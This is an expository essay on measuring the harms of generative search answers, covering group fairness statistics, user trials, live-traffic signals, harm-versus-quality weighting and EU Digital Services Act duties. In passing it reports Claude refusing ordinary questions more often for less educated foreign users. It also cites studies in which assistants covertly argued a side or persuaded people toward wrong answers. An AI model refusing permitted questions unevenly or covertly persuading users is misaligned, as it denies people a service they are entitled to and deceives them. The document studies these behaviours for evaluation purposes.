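System B looks fairer on the absolute gap and the ratio of wrong answers, although both groups would be far better off with System A. An operator could close a gap by giving the better-served group worse answers. The worst-group score wouldn't improve if an operator did that, but it doesn't measure how well the system serves other groups. A system with error rates of 1% and 20% would have the same worst-group score as System A.

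The ratio between groups also depends on whether the evaluator counts refusals or responses. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of questions with no biography. That makes the refusal rate for these users three times the rate without a biography, but their response rate is 92% of the rate without one. The best solution is to publish the rate for every group, along with the number of answers used to calculate it.

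### Small groups and many comparisons

A worst-group score tends to look too bad when the groups are small. If a system is right 80% of the time for each of ten groups, and the evaluator scores 100 answers per group, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 74%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 80% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluation needs about 1,100 independent answers per group. Matched prompts generally need fewer, because both versions of a question are equally difficult. The total rises quickly when traits are combined. Two genders, four ethnic groups, three age bands and two levels of education make 48 combinations, which would take more than 50,000 answers.

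Evaluators can reduce the work by choosing in advance a few combinations of traits that seem likely to matter. They can also use a statistical model that estimates performance for each small group partly from the others. This makes the estimates steadier, but it pulls those for unusual groups towards the average and might have hidden much of the drop in performance for less educated Iranians.

Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would be tested at the 0.25% level. Eloundou and colleagues used this correction when they searched for differences in style, such as simpler language. However, it also misses more real differences, particularly in small groups.

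With very large samples, a gap between groups can be statistically significant but too small to matter to users. With 100,000 prompts, even a difference of less than one percentage point can be significant. Evaluators should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter.

### The privacy cost

Measuring the gap between real groups requires information about real users, and a file linking people's ethnicity or disability to their searches could do serious damage if it leaked. Matched prompts avoid this risk because they need no such information.

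Volunteers can describe themselves, as they did in Wang and colleagues' study, but people willing to share their accounts may not be typical. The study also used only 13 prompts because participants dropped out of longer surveys.

Guessing people's identity from their names or neighbourhoods avoids having to ask them, but it creates sensitive labels without their consent, and many will be wrong. Wrong labels usually make gaps between groups look smaller. If a fifth of the people in each of two equally sized groups have the wrong label, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 6.

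OpenAI had a model analyse private chats after removing personal details, and showed human raters only chats from public datasets. This limits how many people read private messages, but outsiders can't reproduce the results. Publishing only totals also helps protect privacy, provided no group is so small that readers could identify its members.

### When a different answer is right

An evaluator who treats every difference in answers between groups as bias would penalise a system for some correct answers. Voters in two states may need to be told different registration deadlines, and a pregnant woman may need different advice about a medicine than other patients do. Identical answers would be harmful in both cases.

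People disagree more about whether a model should vary its answers based on guesses about the user. Eloundou and colleagues note that a name is not reliable evidence of someone's ethnicity or gender, which is a reason to ignore it, but that personalised answers might be more useful on average. In their study, a model sometimes recommended Asian restaurants to users with Asian-sounding names. Some of those users may have welcomed the suggestion, while others will have found it insulting.

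Style raises the same issue. Someone who is still learning English may prefer short sentences, but that doesn't justify leaving out a warning or mocking their grammar. Research cited in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that Black users want to choose when a model uses their dialect, so offering them a choice seems better than guessing their preference.

It can be hard to tell which group a difference harms. Both models that Kearney and colleagues tested tended to advise non-White users to seek medical attention more often than White users with the same symptoms. That might protect non-White users, or it might waste their time and money. Older users were less likely to get this advice, which is more worrying because medical risk tends to increase with age.

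Before the test, experts can mark which facts about the user should change each answer. The evaluator can then count the answers that change when they shouldn't and those that stay the same when they should change. A relevant fact that the user has stated is a good reason to change an answer, while a guess from a name or dialect rarely is. If the system lacks a fact it needs, it can ask the user or give the advice for each case, such as one dose for adults and another for children.

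## What live traffic and user studies can show

The company that runs a generative search product can see which links people click, what they ask next, how they rate answers, what they complain about and whether they come back. This data comes from real questions and costs little to collect. But it is hard to detect false answers this way, because people who believe them usually behave as they would if the answers were true.

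| Signal | Why it can miss a harm |
|---|---|
| Click on a cited page | The reader may skim the page without looking for the claim |
| No click | The reader may have got everything they needed, or may have believed a mistake |
| Follow-up question | It can mean interest, confusion or doubt, and a reader who suspects nothing has no reason to ask |
| Rating | People rate what they can see, such as speed and clarity |
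| Complaint | It comes only from people who noticed the problem and bothered to report it |
| Return visit | People go back to a convenient product, and may never learn that an earlier answer was wrong |

Users can be more satisfied with a search tool without performing any better. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study by Liang and others in which people did 24 tasks with Bing Chat and with ordinary Bing search. They were more satisfied with the chatbot and felt more successful, but their performance was no different.

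Return visits are also a poor sign of accuracy, because people need feedback to learn that an assistant is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss two-choice questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust an always-right model 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. The questions were hard (an earlier group had got only 47% right), so participants had little knowledge to fall back on. Many people who use a search engine also know little about what they are looking up, and they rarely get feedback.

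Ratings do reflect faults that people can see. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looking for live events took longer and did worse when a chatbot replaced the usual filters, and they gave the chatbot lower ratings. Insults and unnecessary refusals are probably visible enough to draw complaints too.

For hidden faults, other complaints drown out the signal. Suppose that 1% of answers are harmful, and that 5% of readers press the thumbs-down button after a harmful answer and 2% after any other. A million answers will produce 20,300 thumbs-down, of which only 500 are for harmful answers. Halving the number of harmful answers would reduce the total by less than 1%. (The rates are invented.)

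### A field experiment on AI Overviews

Randomized experiments on a live search engine normally need the operator's help. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did without it by writing a Chrome extension that changed what people saw on Google. They recruited 1,065 American desktop users in January 2026, fewer than the 1,500 or so planned in their preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*. They randomly assigned 396 people to the standard Google results, 374 to results with AI Overviews removed and the other results moved up to fill the gap, and 295 to Google's AI Mode. The extension recorded searches and clicks for two weeks.

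Google produced an overview, or would have done, for about 42% of searches. The first two rows cover only those searches:

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on unpaid links to other sites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Ratings of satisfaction, information quality and ease of use, out of 5 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 4.0 to 4.1 |

The overviews cut organic (unpaid) clicks by 38% and increased searches without a click by 33%. Agarwal and Sen report in a later article that these figures are 39.8% and 34.5% in a revised version of the paper. People did not search significantly more or less often. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

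*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an earlier observational study, also found that people clicked less when an overview appeared. They clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on 1% of visits. Overviews may appear for questions that need fewer clicks anyway, which could account for the difference. In the experiment this seems to have mattered little, since people clicked almost as often when the extension hid an overview (0.61 clicks) as when Google produced none (0.63 to 0.66).

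Hiding the overview raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 in searches where it appeared at the top of the page, but had no effect where it appeared lower down. Google chooses the position, so the type of question may explain part of the difference between positions.

The experiment provides strong evidence about clicks but much weaker evidence about harm. People who click less have fewer chances to notice that a page doesn't support an overview's claim, but Agarwal and Sen did not check whether the overviews were accurate or what people learned from them.

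The lack of any gain in satisfaction should also be interpreted cautiously. Participants were rating Google as a whole, after two weeks in which most of their searches had no overview, and they might not have noticed saving a few seconds per search. More than 95% of participants in both groups noticed no change to the page or were unsure. Satisfaction scores that didn't change when every overview was removed won't change when one bad answer in a thousand is fixed.

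The survey could detect when people disliked an interface. Average ratings in the AI Mode group were between 2.9 and 3.2, even though many of the unhappiest participants had probably left by then. Some had installed other extensions to avoid AI Mode. Because so many participants dropped out, Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode results as exploratory.

### Citations, trust and preference

In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), adding references to answers from Google's AI Overviews increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was the same whether the references were valid or were broken or invented. References had a larger effect on people with less education. The 4,927 participants were representative of American adults, and the answers covered nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. The experiment measured stated trust,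 so it doesn't show how many people came to believe something false.

Votes between competing answers have a similar weakness. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who had asked a question and compared two anonymous answers side by side. People tended to prefer the answer with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the study also used a language model to check whether each citation supported its claim. In a statistical model of the votes, irrelevant citations were associated with being preferred almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285).

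In this kind of model, each unit of difference between the two answers, on the study's normalised scale, multiplies the odds of winning by e^*b*, where *b* is the coefficient. One more unit of supporting citations would raise an even chance of winning to 57.1%, and one more unit of irrelevant citations would raise it to 56.8%. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Voters also preferred longer answers, which probably contain more citations of both kinds.

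Readers seldom look at the sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Even so, they clicked or hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references for every assistant. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, including for systems with less accurate references. In Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues' *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), 20 people used Microsoft's Copilot in a browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but people felt no need to check them. Those who did check facts often went to the same sources as Copilot, so they would have missed any mistakes in those sources.

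An operator that selects systems by votes or trust ratings could therefore end up with answers that have more links but are no better supported by the linked sources. The operator can check for this by replacing the links in some good answers with irrelevant ones and asking new raters to compare the two versions. If the raters show no preference, their ratings can't be used to detect bad citations.

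Whether lower trust is a good or bad result depends on whether the answer was wrong, so an evaluator needs to measure people's decisions as well as their trust. Li and Aral found that highlighting text by the model's confidence made people trust an answer less, even when the confidence was high. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), highlighting doubtful text helped people spot errors and make better decisions. But in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw explanations written by a model detected fewer errors.

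### What people end up believing or deciding

The clearest evidence that good answers may not lead to good decisions comes from a medical trial. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios describing a medical problem at home. Each person had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

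The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any method they liked, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The table gives the share that included at least one relevant condition:

| | Model given the whole scenario | Model's side of the conversation | Participant's final answer |
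|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left important details out of their first message. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Participants also had trouble picking out the good suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were right, compared with 39% of those participants listed at the end.

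The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and only 43% of all responses were right.

Tests without real users did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model got more than 80% while the people using it got less than 20%. Language models simulating patients did better than real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the participants' results. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Participants also read about symptoms rather than experiencing them. Even so, a high benchmark score is not enough to show that the public will benefit.

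In a smaller trial using a search page, *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) asked 261 people one of three health questions, such as whether traction helps with back pain. Of those shown ten ordinary links, 65.9% answered correctly. Of those also shown an AI overview, 43.2% did, though they were almost as confident. In a third group, whose chatbot taught search skills instead of giving answers, 52.2% answered correctly. The first two groups had only 80 to 90 people each, so the true gap between them could be from about 8 to 37 points.

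People did worse when the overview contained a wrong answer, so the size of the gap depends on how often that happened and doesn't apply to a product with a different error rate. The 2023 study of consumer choice found the same pattern. People did about as well with the model as with ordinary search when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

Future trials could randomly show people right or wrong overviews and report the two results separately. As an invented example, suppose people answer correctly 80% of the time after a right overview, 20% after a wrong one and 65% with links alone. If overviews are right with probability *a*, people will be correct 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) of the time, which exceeds 65% only if *a* is above 75%. Evaluators can then estimate *a* from an offline test and update it when the product changes.

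Overviews can also shift opinions on questions with no agreed answer. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Summaries that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes in the matching direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries that stressed harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

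Effects measured immediately may not last, and effects found in a laboratory may not appear in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found, as its title says, little change when an assistant covertly argued a side for eight weeks. In *Althea* (2026), a study of AI help with fact-checking, accuracy in both chatbot groups had fallen by a second round of testing, in which people who had searched for themselves did best. User trials should therefore include a follow-up test where possible.

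### How many answers a live experiment needs

An operator may want to know whether a new version reduces harm among its real users. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level, a common rule of thumb for the number of answers in each arm is:

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *p* is the current rate of harm and *d* is the change to detect. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a 20% cut in a rate of 0.1%, *d* is 0.0002, so:

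*n* ≈ 16 × 0.001 × 0.999/0.0002² ≈ 400,000

A more exact formula, which allows for the lower rate in the second arm, gives about 353,000. Rarer harms need proportionally more answers:

| Current rate | Rate after a 20% cut | Answers needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3,600 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.008% | 4,000,000 |

The control group in Agarwal and Sen's experiment saw roughly 15,000 overviews, which was plenty for measuring clicks. If one in a thousand had been dangerous, the group would have seen about 15 dangerous ones. Collecting 400,000 overviews at the same rate of searching would take nearly 10,000 people in each arm for two weeks, which Google could easily arrange but few outsiders could.

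These numbers hold only if somebody labels every answer correctly. Reading 800,000 answers at 30 seconds each would take about 6,700 hours. A model judge would be quicker, but its false alarms would obscure the difference between the arms, as they do with rare toxic output. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1.089% of answers in one arm and 1.071% in the other, and detecting that gap takes more than 5 million answers per arm.

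Answers shown to the same person are also not fully independent, so the experiment needs even more of them. If each person sees 50 answers and the correlation between them is 0.02, it needs 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98 times as many answers, or about twice as many as if they were independent.

Testing where harm is common is usually more practical. If 5% of answers to questions about drug doses are harmful, detecting a 20% cut in that rate takes about 7,600 answers per arm. An operator can also run the new version on a sample of logged questions, without showing users the results, and compare its answers with the old version's answers to the same questions. This keeps differences between questions from affecting the comparison and puts no users at risk, but it can't show how people would have reacted.

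### Staged release and monitoring

A staged release limits the damage from a bad update. The operator might release a new version to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stop if the harm rate passes a limit set in advance. Small stages can detect only large increases in harm. Detecting a doubling of a 0.1% rate takes about 24,000 labelled answers per arm, and detecting a 20% change takes far more. Daily significance tests will also produce many false alarms, so the stopping rule needs to allow for repeated checks.

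After release, reviewers can label a random sample of logged answers each week. If 5% of answers contain a false claim, a weekly sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a move from 5% to 6% in one week is weak evidence of a real change. The log needs to include the pages retrieved for each answer. When the operator replaces its model judge, it should have the old and new judges label the same batch, because the change of judge may otherwise look like a change in the product.

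Incident reports from users, journalists and doctors can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for. They can't show how often a harm occurs, because the number of reports depends on publicity and on how easy the report button is to find. A better use is to turn each confirmed incident into a set of similar test questions and to search the logs for other people who received the same bad advice. The operator may then be able to warn them.

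### Who bears the risk, and who can look

Experiments on live users expose some people to the worse version. This seems acceptable when nobody knows which version is worse and the likely harms are minor. Sending people to a version that earlier tests have shown to be more dangerous is much harder to justify. Questions about suicide or poisoning are best left out of live experiments unless the change is an urgent safety fix, in which case withholding it from a control group may be worse.

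Researchers have found ways to reduce the risk. Participants in the medical trial worked on invented scenarios, so nobody acted on bad advice about their own symptoms. Jones and colleagues told participants beforehand that the study would involve some deception, and promised them a full explanation afterwards. Agarwal and Sen obtained consent and changed only the layout of search pages. Users of commercial products seldom know which experiments they are in.

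Outsiders rarely have access to a live product's users or logs. Audits with fixed questions can assess a system's answers, but not how many people see each one. A browser extension could help if it saved the overviews volunteers saw, along with the cited pages, and sent a random sample to reviewers. This would give a harm rate for real searches, but only for people willing to share them.

Providers have published little that could replace such access. Google says that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". Xu and colleagues, who quote this statement in their audit of trending searches, found that cited pages failed to support 11% of claims. Google has also said that overviews send higher-quality clicks to websites, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on a site or how often they left immediately.

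The best-known production figure comes from *AI Overviews: About last week*, which Google's head of search, Liz Reid, published in May 2024 after AI Overviews gave a series of absurd answers, including advice to put glue on pizza. She wrote that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure leaves out false claims that break no policy, and it counts each distinct query once, however many people saw the answer. To be useful to outsiders, a published rate needs to count an answer each time someone sees it, and to come with the definition of harm, the sampling method, the number of answers reviewed and the judge's error rates.

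## Weighing harm against answer quality

An evaluation gives an operator separate results for accuracy, source support, toxicity, refusals and gaps between groups. A single version of the system is seldom best on all of them, so someone has to decide how much extra harm to accept for a more useful service.

When evaluators average quality and safety scores, they decide how to weigh harm against quality without noticing it. Suppose a system answers 85% of questions well, and 99.99% of its answers contain no abuse. The average is about 92.5%. If toxic answers become ten times as common, the average falls by only 0.045 points, and raising the share of good answers to 85.1% more than makes up for it. With equal weights, one more good answer cancels out one more toxic one. The two answers may also go to different people, and a user who gets a dangerous drug dose does not benefit when another user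 gets a better recipe.

An answer can be harmful even when its facts are right. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but still lent credibility to conspiracy theories. Such answers could score well on accuracy, so they need to be counted separately.

An evaluator can choose weights openly and subtract a penalty for each harm instead of averaging. The evaluator can also cap the harms and pick the best system that stays under the caps, or publish every result separately and leave the weighing to readers.

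### How the penalty picks the winner

Two hypothetical systems each receive 1,000 questions. System A answers all of them, 850 correctly and 150 incorrectly. System B answers 700, 650 correctly and 50 incorrectly, and declines the other 300. A correct answer scores one point, an incorrect answer loses *k* points, and a refusal scores zero.

| Penalty *k* | System A: 850 − 150*k* | System B: 650 − 50*k* | Winner |
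|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 850 | 650 | A |
| 1 | 700 | 600 | A |
| 2 | 550 | 550 | Tie |
| 3 | 400 | 500 | B |
| 5 | 100 | 400 | B |

A gives 200 more right answers than B and 100 more wrong ones, so they tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is twice the credit for a right one (*k* = 2). Under the abstention rule described earlier, a system facing this penalty should answer only when it is at least two-thirds sure. A scores higher at *k* = 1 and B at *k* = 3, so an evaluator who publishes the scores for only one of these values in effect chooses the winner. Publishing the tie point lets readers see which system suits their own purpose.

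The score also counts a refusal as harmless, but whether it is depends on what people do next. Suppose everyone B refuses to answer finds an answer elsewhere, and a share *f* of those answers are right. B's users then end up with 650 + 300*f* right answers and 350 − 300*f* wrong ones. When *f* is two-thirds, that makes 850 right and 150 wrong, the same as for A. If *f* is higher, B's users get more right answers and fewer wrong ones than A's, and if it is lower the reverse is true, whatever the penalty. The penalty matters again only if some people give up without an answer. Studying what people do after a refusal might therefore help more in choosing between A and B than debating the value of *k*.

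### Adding dangerous errors

Now suppose that 12 of A's errors and 2 of B's are dangerous. If we deduct one point for an ordinary error and *d* points for a dangerous one, A scores 712 − 12*d* and B scores 602 − 2*d*. A wins if *d* is below 11, they tie at 11, and B wins above that. Few people could say with confidence whether a dangerous error is 8 or 15 times as bad as an ordinary one. The tie point is also unstable because it depends on a few answers. If A made 8 dangerous errors in a second test instead of 12, the tie point would move from 11 to about 18.

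Evaluators who set a cap on dangerous errors don't need to choose *d*. If the cap is 5 per 1,000 questions, A fails, however good its other answers are. B made only 2, but with so few cases its true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 per 1,000. Evaluators should compare the cap with the top of the plausible range, not with the observed rate. If B made 4 dangerous errors in 2,000 questions, the top of the range would be about 4.6 per 1,000 and B would pass.

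Caps on harm have their own problems. Somebody still has to choose the number, and under a cap of 5, a system that scores 4.9 passes while one that scores 5.1 fails, although the difference may be due to chance. An operator gets no credit for reducing harm far below the cap. Caps also reward refusals, so answer quality needs a minimum too.

The cap can be stricter for some topics. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* notes that Google's search guidelines set a higher standard for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety. Evaluators could use the same category to decide which topics get the strictest caps.

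### Splitting the results by language

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 questions were in English and 200 in Swahili:

| | A: right | A: wrong | B: right | B: wrong | B: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 710 | 90 | 610 | 10 | 180 |
| Swahili | 140 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 120 |

With a penalty of 3 for every wrong answer, B scores higher than A in English (580 to 440) and overall (500 to 400), while A scores higher in Swahili (−40 to −80). But if the evaluator averages the scores per question in each language and weights the languages equally, A scores higher overall, with 0.175 to B's 0.163.

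Both Swahili scores are below zero, so a system that declined every Swahili question would score higher than A and B in that language. At this penalty, using B in English and giving no generated answers in Swahili yields the highest total. That reduces harm to Swahili speakers but denies them a service that English speakers get. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on how good ordinary search is in Swahili, which neither score measures.

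These methods work best together. Evaluators can cap a few severe harms, publish the counts for each language and group, and use a weighted score only to choose among the systems that pass. Similarly, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, accept that choosing a system eventually requires a ranking, but want the weighted total to be only a final reporting step, because "aggregation is itself a form of concealment".

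### Harms that no single answer shows

Suppose 100,000 people ask a system when voter registration closes, and the system has a 1% error rate. If errors are independent, about 1,000 people will get a wrong date. If the system instead has a 1% chance of giving everyone the same wrong date, the expected number of people misinformed is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000. A mistake on that scale could change the result of an election. It is also easier to notice, and a single correction fixes it for everyone.

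The overall error rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, which is another reason to repeat each question and publish its error rate separately. Using several products may protect people less than they expect, because different models can make the same mistake, as they did in the election study.

Dependence on a few sources is also visible only across many answers. Each answer may cite an excellent page, but if most answers cite the same site, its mistakes will spread widely. One way to measure this concentration is to square each site's share of all citations, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. If one site gets 60% of the citations and four others get 10% each, the result is 1/(0.36 + 0.04), or 2.5. The system cites five sites, but its citations are about as concentrated as if it cited two or three equally. The same calculation for ordinary search results would provide a baseline.

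Mitra and colleagues are more worried about the concentration of power in the companies that run these systems. Even if a company behaves responsibly, an autocratic government could pressure it and influence what many people read.

They also discuss the "paradox of reuse", Taraborelli's name for what happens when a search engine displays a site's content without sending visitors to the site. Sites such as Wikipedia make search more useful and have received readers and income in return. If generated answers reduce those visits, fewer people may produce the pages on which future answers depend. Meanwhile, a system's accuracy could keep improving for years, because the existing pages would stay online for some time.

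Google disputes the evidence for such losses. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews hit by EU antitrust complaint from independent publishers* quotes a spokesperson who called the data behind such claims "highly incomplete and skewed" and pointed out that traffic also changes with the seasons and with search updates. This is a fair objection to comparing a site's visits before and after a launch. It doesn't apply to the randomized experiment on AI Overviews described earlier, which found a large drop in clicks. However, that experiment did not measure publishers' income or whether they published less.

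The European Commission is investigating whether Google distorts competition by using publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment or a meaningful way to opt out, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, reports that the five publisher groups have added evidence from the July launch of AI Overviews in France.

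Generated text can also degrade the web that later answers draw on. Mitra and colleagues warn that easily produced, low-quality pages make it harder for readers to recognise careful work, and that training new models on such text may make those models worse. They also expect people who get used to neat summaries to get worse at spotting misinformation. An audit of one month's answers can't detect these effects; that would take repeated measurements over several years.

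### Multiplying an error rate by search volume

The earlier estimate of about 7 million wrong AI Overviews an hour came from multiplying an error rate by search volume. This works only if the test includes each kind of question about as often as people ask it.

Suppose popular questions make up 80% of searches and have a 2% error rate, while rare questions make up 20% and have a 20% error rate. The true error rate across all searches is 5.6%. A test with equal numbers of popular and rare questions would give 11%, nearly double the true rate. A random sample of live searches avoids this problem.

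A count of wrong answers is also very different from a count of people harmed. If people read half of the 7 million wrong overviews, one error in ten matters, and one reader in five acts on it, the total is 70,000 an hour. If each of those three guesses could be half or double the true figure, the answer could be anywhere from about 9,000 to 560,000. Some of those people would have made the same mistake after an ordinary search, so the harm that the overviews added is smaller still. (All the rates in these two examples are invented, apart from the 7 million.)

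Multiplying by search volume is easier to defend when comparing two versions of a product that get the same searches, because many of the unknown factors will be similar for both. An overall figure for harm, however, needs evidence for every step between the wrong answer and the injury.

### Common metrics or real-world outcomes

Common metrics would make products easier to compare and stop each company from choosing the definition that makes its product look best. That choice matters because the same audit can yield a rate of 2.7% or 58%, depending on the definition. A regulator can also enforce a fixed threshold.

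Weidinger and colleagues support shared standards and institutions, using American car safety as a model. Congress passed a safety law in 1966, and the road safety agency that grew out of it estimated that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. Shared testing facilities would also help researchers with small budgets. Running Stanford's HELM benchmark once on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours of processor time for the others.

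Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that evaluators should measure what happens to people instead of relying on scores for a system's output. They define a system's utility as:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

Capability is a set of measurements. For an election assistant, it might include whether voters know the right deadline and whether they can later check a new one for themselves. "Before" can mean the same person's earlier performance or their current performance without help. The first comparison shows whether people have learned anything lasting, and the second shows how much the system helps at the time.

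As evidence, Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in which systems did well on standard tests but disappointed in use. In one, a hospital model for predicting sepsis missed 67% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. That model isn't generative, and a list of failures can't show how often good test scores lead to good outcomes. The medical trial described earlier is stronger evidence for their argument, because the models did well on their own in the same scenarios where they failed to help the public.

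The two positions overlap a good deal. Weidinger and colleagues also want metrics to reflect performance in real use, and say that evaluation can't be "one size fits all", while Mondal and Bhardwaj want shared reporting standards. The main disagreement is over whether a good score for the answers alone can ever justify releasing a product. People who favour thresholds can reply that outcome studies take months, products change faster than that, and few trials are large enough to detect rare harms. A company free to choose which outcomes to measure could also pick ones that make its product look good.

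Researchers could settle much of this by running user trials with several systems whose scores differ, to see whether people make better decisions with the higher-scoring ones. If they do, researchers can use the score instead of running more trials, at least until the products or their users change. Otherwise, a threshold based on the score would give false reassurance.

Until then, common definitions and denominators seem worth adopting, because they make results comparable without setting a standard for what is acceptable. Common thresholds are easier to defend for the few errors that are dangerous in themselves, such as recommending an overdose. Those thresholds would still need revision as evidence comes in. Weidinger and colleagues note that COVID-19 vaccines had already been through trials when reports of heart inflammation after vaccination led to a warning and changed dosage advice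 for males aged 12 to 17.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some of this work a legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as "very large". Under the text published by the Council of the EU, their providers must assess systemic risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider how severe and probable each risk is, along with regional and linguistic differences.

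The list of systemic risks covers illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public security, public health, minors and people's well-being, as well as effects on gender-based violence. Inaccuracy is not itself on the list, so a wrong film date would probably fall outside it, but wrong drug doses or voting deadlines could qualify. The fundamental rights include dignity, non-discrimination and media pluralism, so abusive answers, worse service for some groups and news sites' loss of traffic may also count.

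Providers must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" steps to reduce the risks they find. They must also undergo independent audits and publish their risk assessments, though they may remove confidential material. The rules on risk assessment set no maximum error rate and prescribe no metric. The law encourages voluntary auditing standards and codes of conduct with performance indicators, which could lead to common metrics.

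As of early December 2026, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers generative answers only partly. Google submitted a special risk assessment for AI Overviews before launching them in the EU, and the Commission was reviewing it in August 2025 (Ferrari, 2025, *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA*). On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot with the "very large" label. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties that come with the label (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue.

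It is less clear whether the duties extend to answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) suggests that a request for the names of local candidates should be covered, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for including the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the chat function is not included, the same question could be covered one day and not the next, depending on whether the model searched the web. Evaluators therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to record which answers used the web.

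Critics doubt that the assessments have achieved much so far. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) calls the first annual overview by the European Board for Digital Services largely a "descriptive compilation". Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress on elections and public debate in the company reports published in November 2025.

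The law's rules on data access may prove more useful to outside evaluators. Approved researchers can request internal company data to study systemic risks. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch describes using this right to ask how many people still visit websites after a search. Similar requests could reveal how many people saw a particular wrong answer.

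### A reporting checklist

Medical researchers use a standard called CONSORT that lists what a report of a clinical trial should disclose, and Mondal and Bhardwaj want something similar for generative AI. A report on generative search should disclose at least:

- the product, dates, locations, languages and account settings, and which answers used web search
- where the questions came from, whom they represent, and which ones were adversarial
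- the definition of each harm, what the evaluator counted, and the denominator
- the numbers of right answers, wrong answers, refusals and technical failures
- who or what judged the answers, and the judge's error rates for each system and language
- margins of error that allow for repeated questions and for several claims from one answer
- results for every language and group, with dangerous errors counted separately
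- any weights or caps, when the evaluator chose them, and the values at which the ranking changes
- how the alternative, such as ordinary search, performed on the same questions
- which harms the study could not have detected, including those visible only across many answers
- who paid for the work, and how others can get the questions, answers and saved pages
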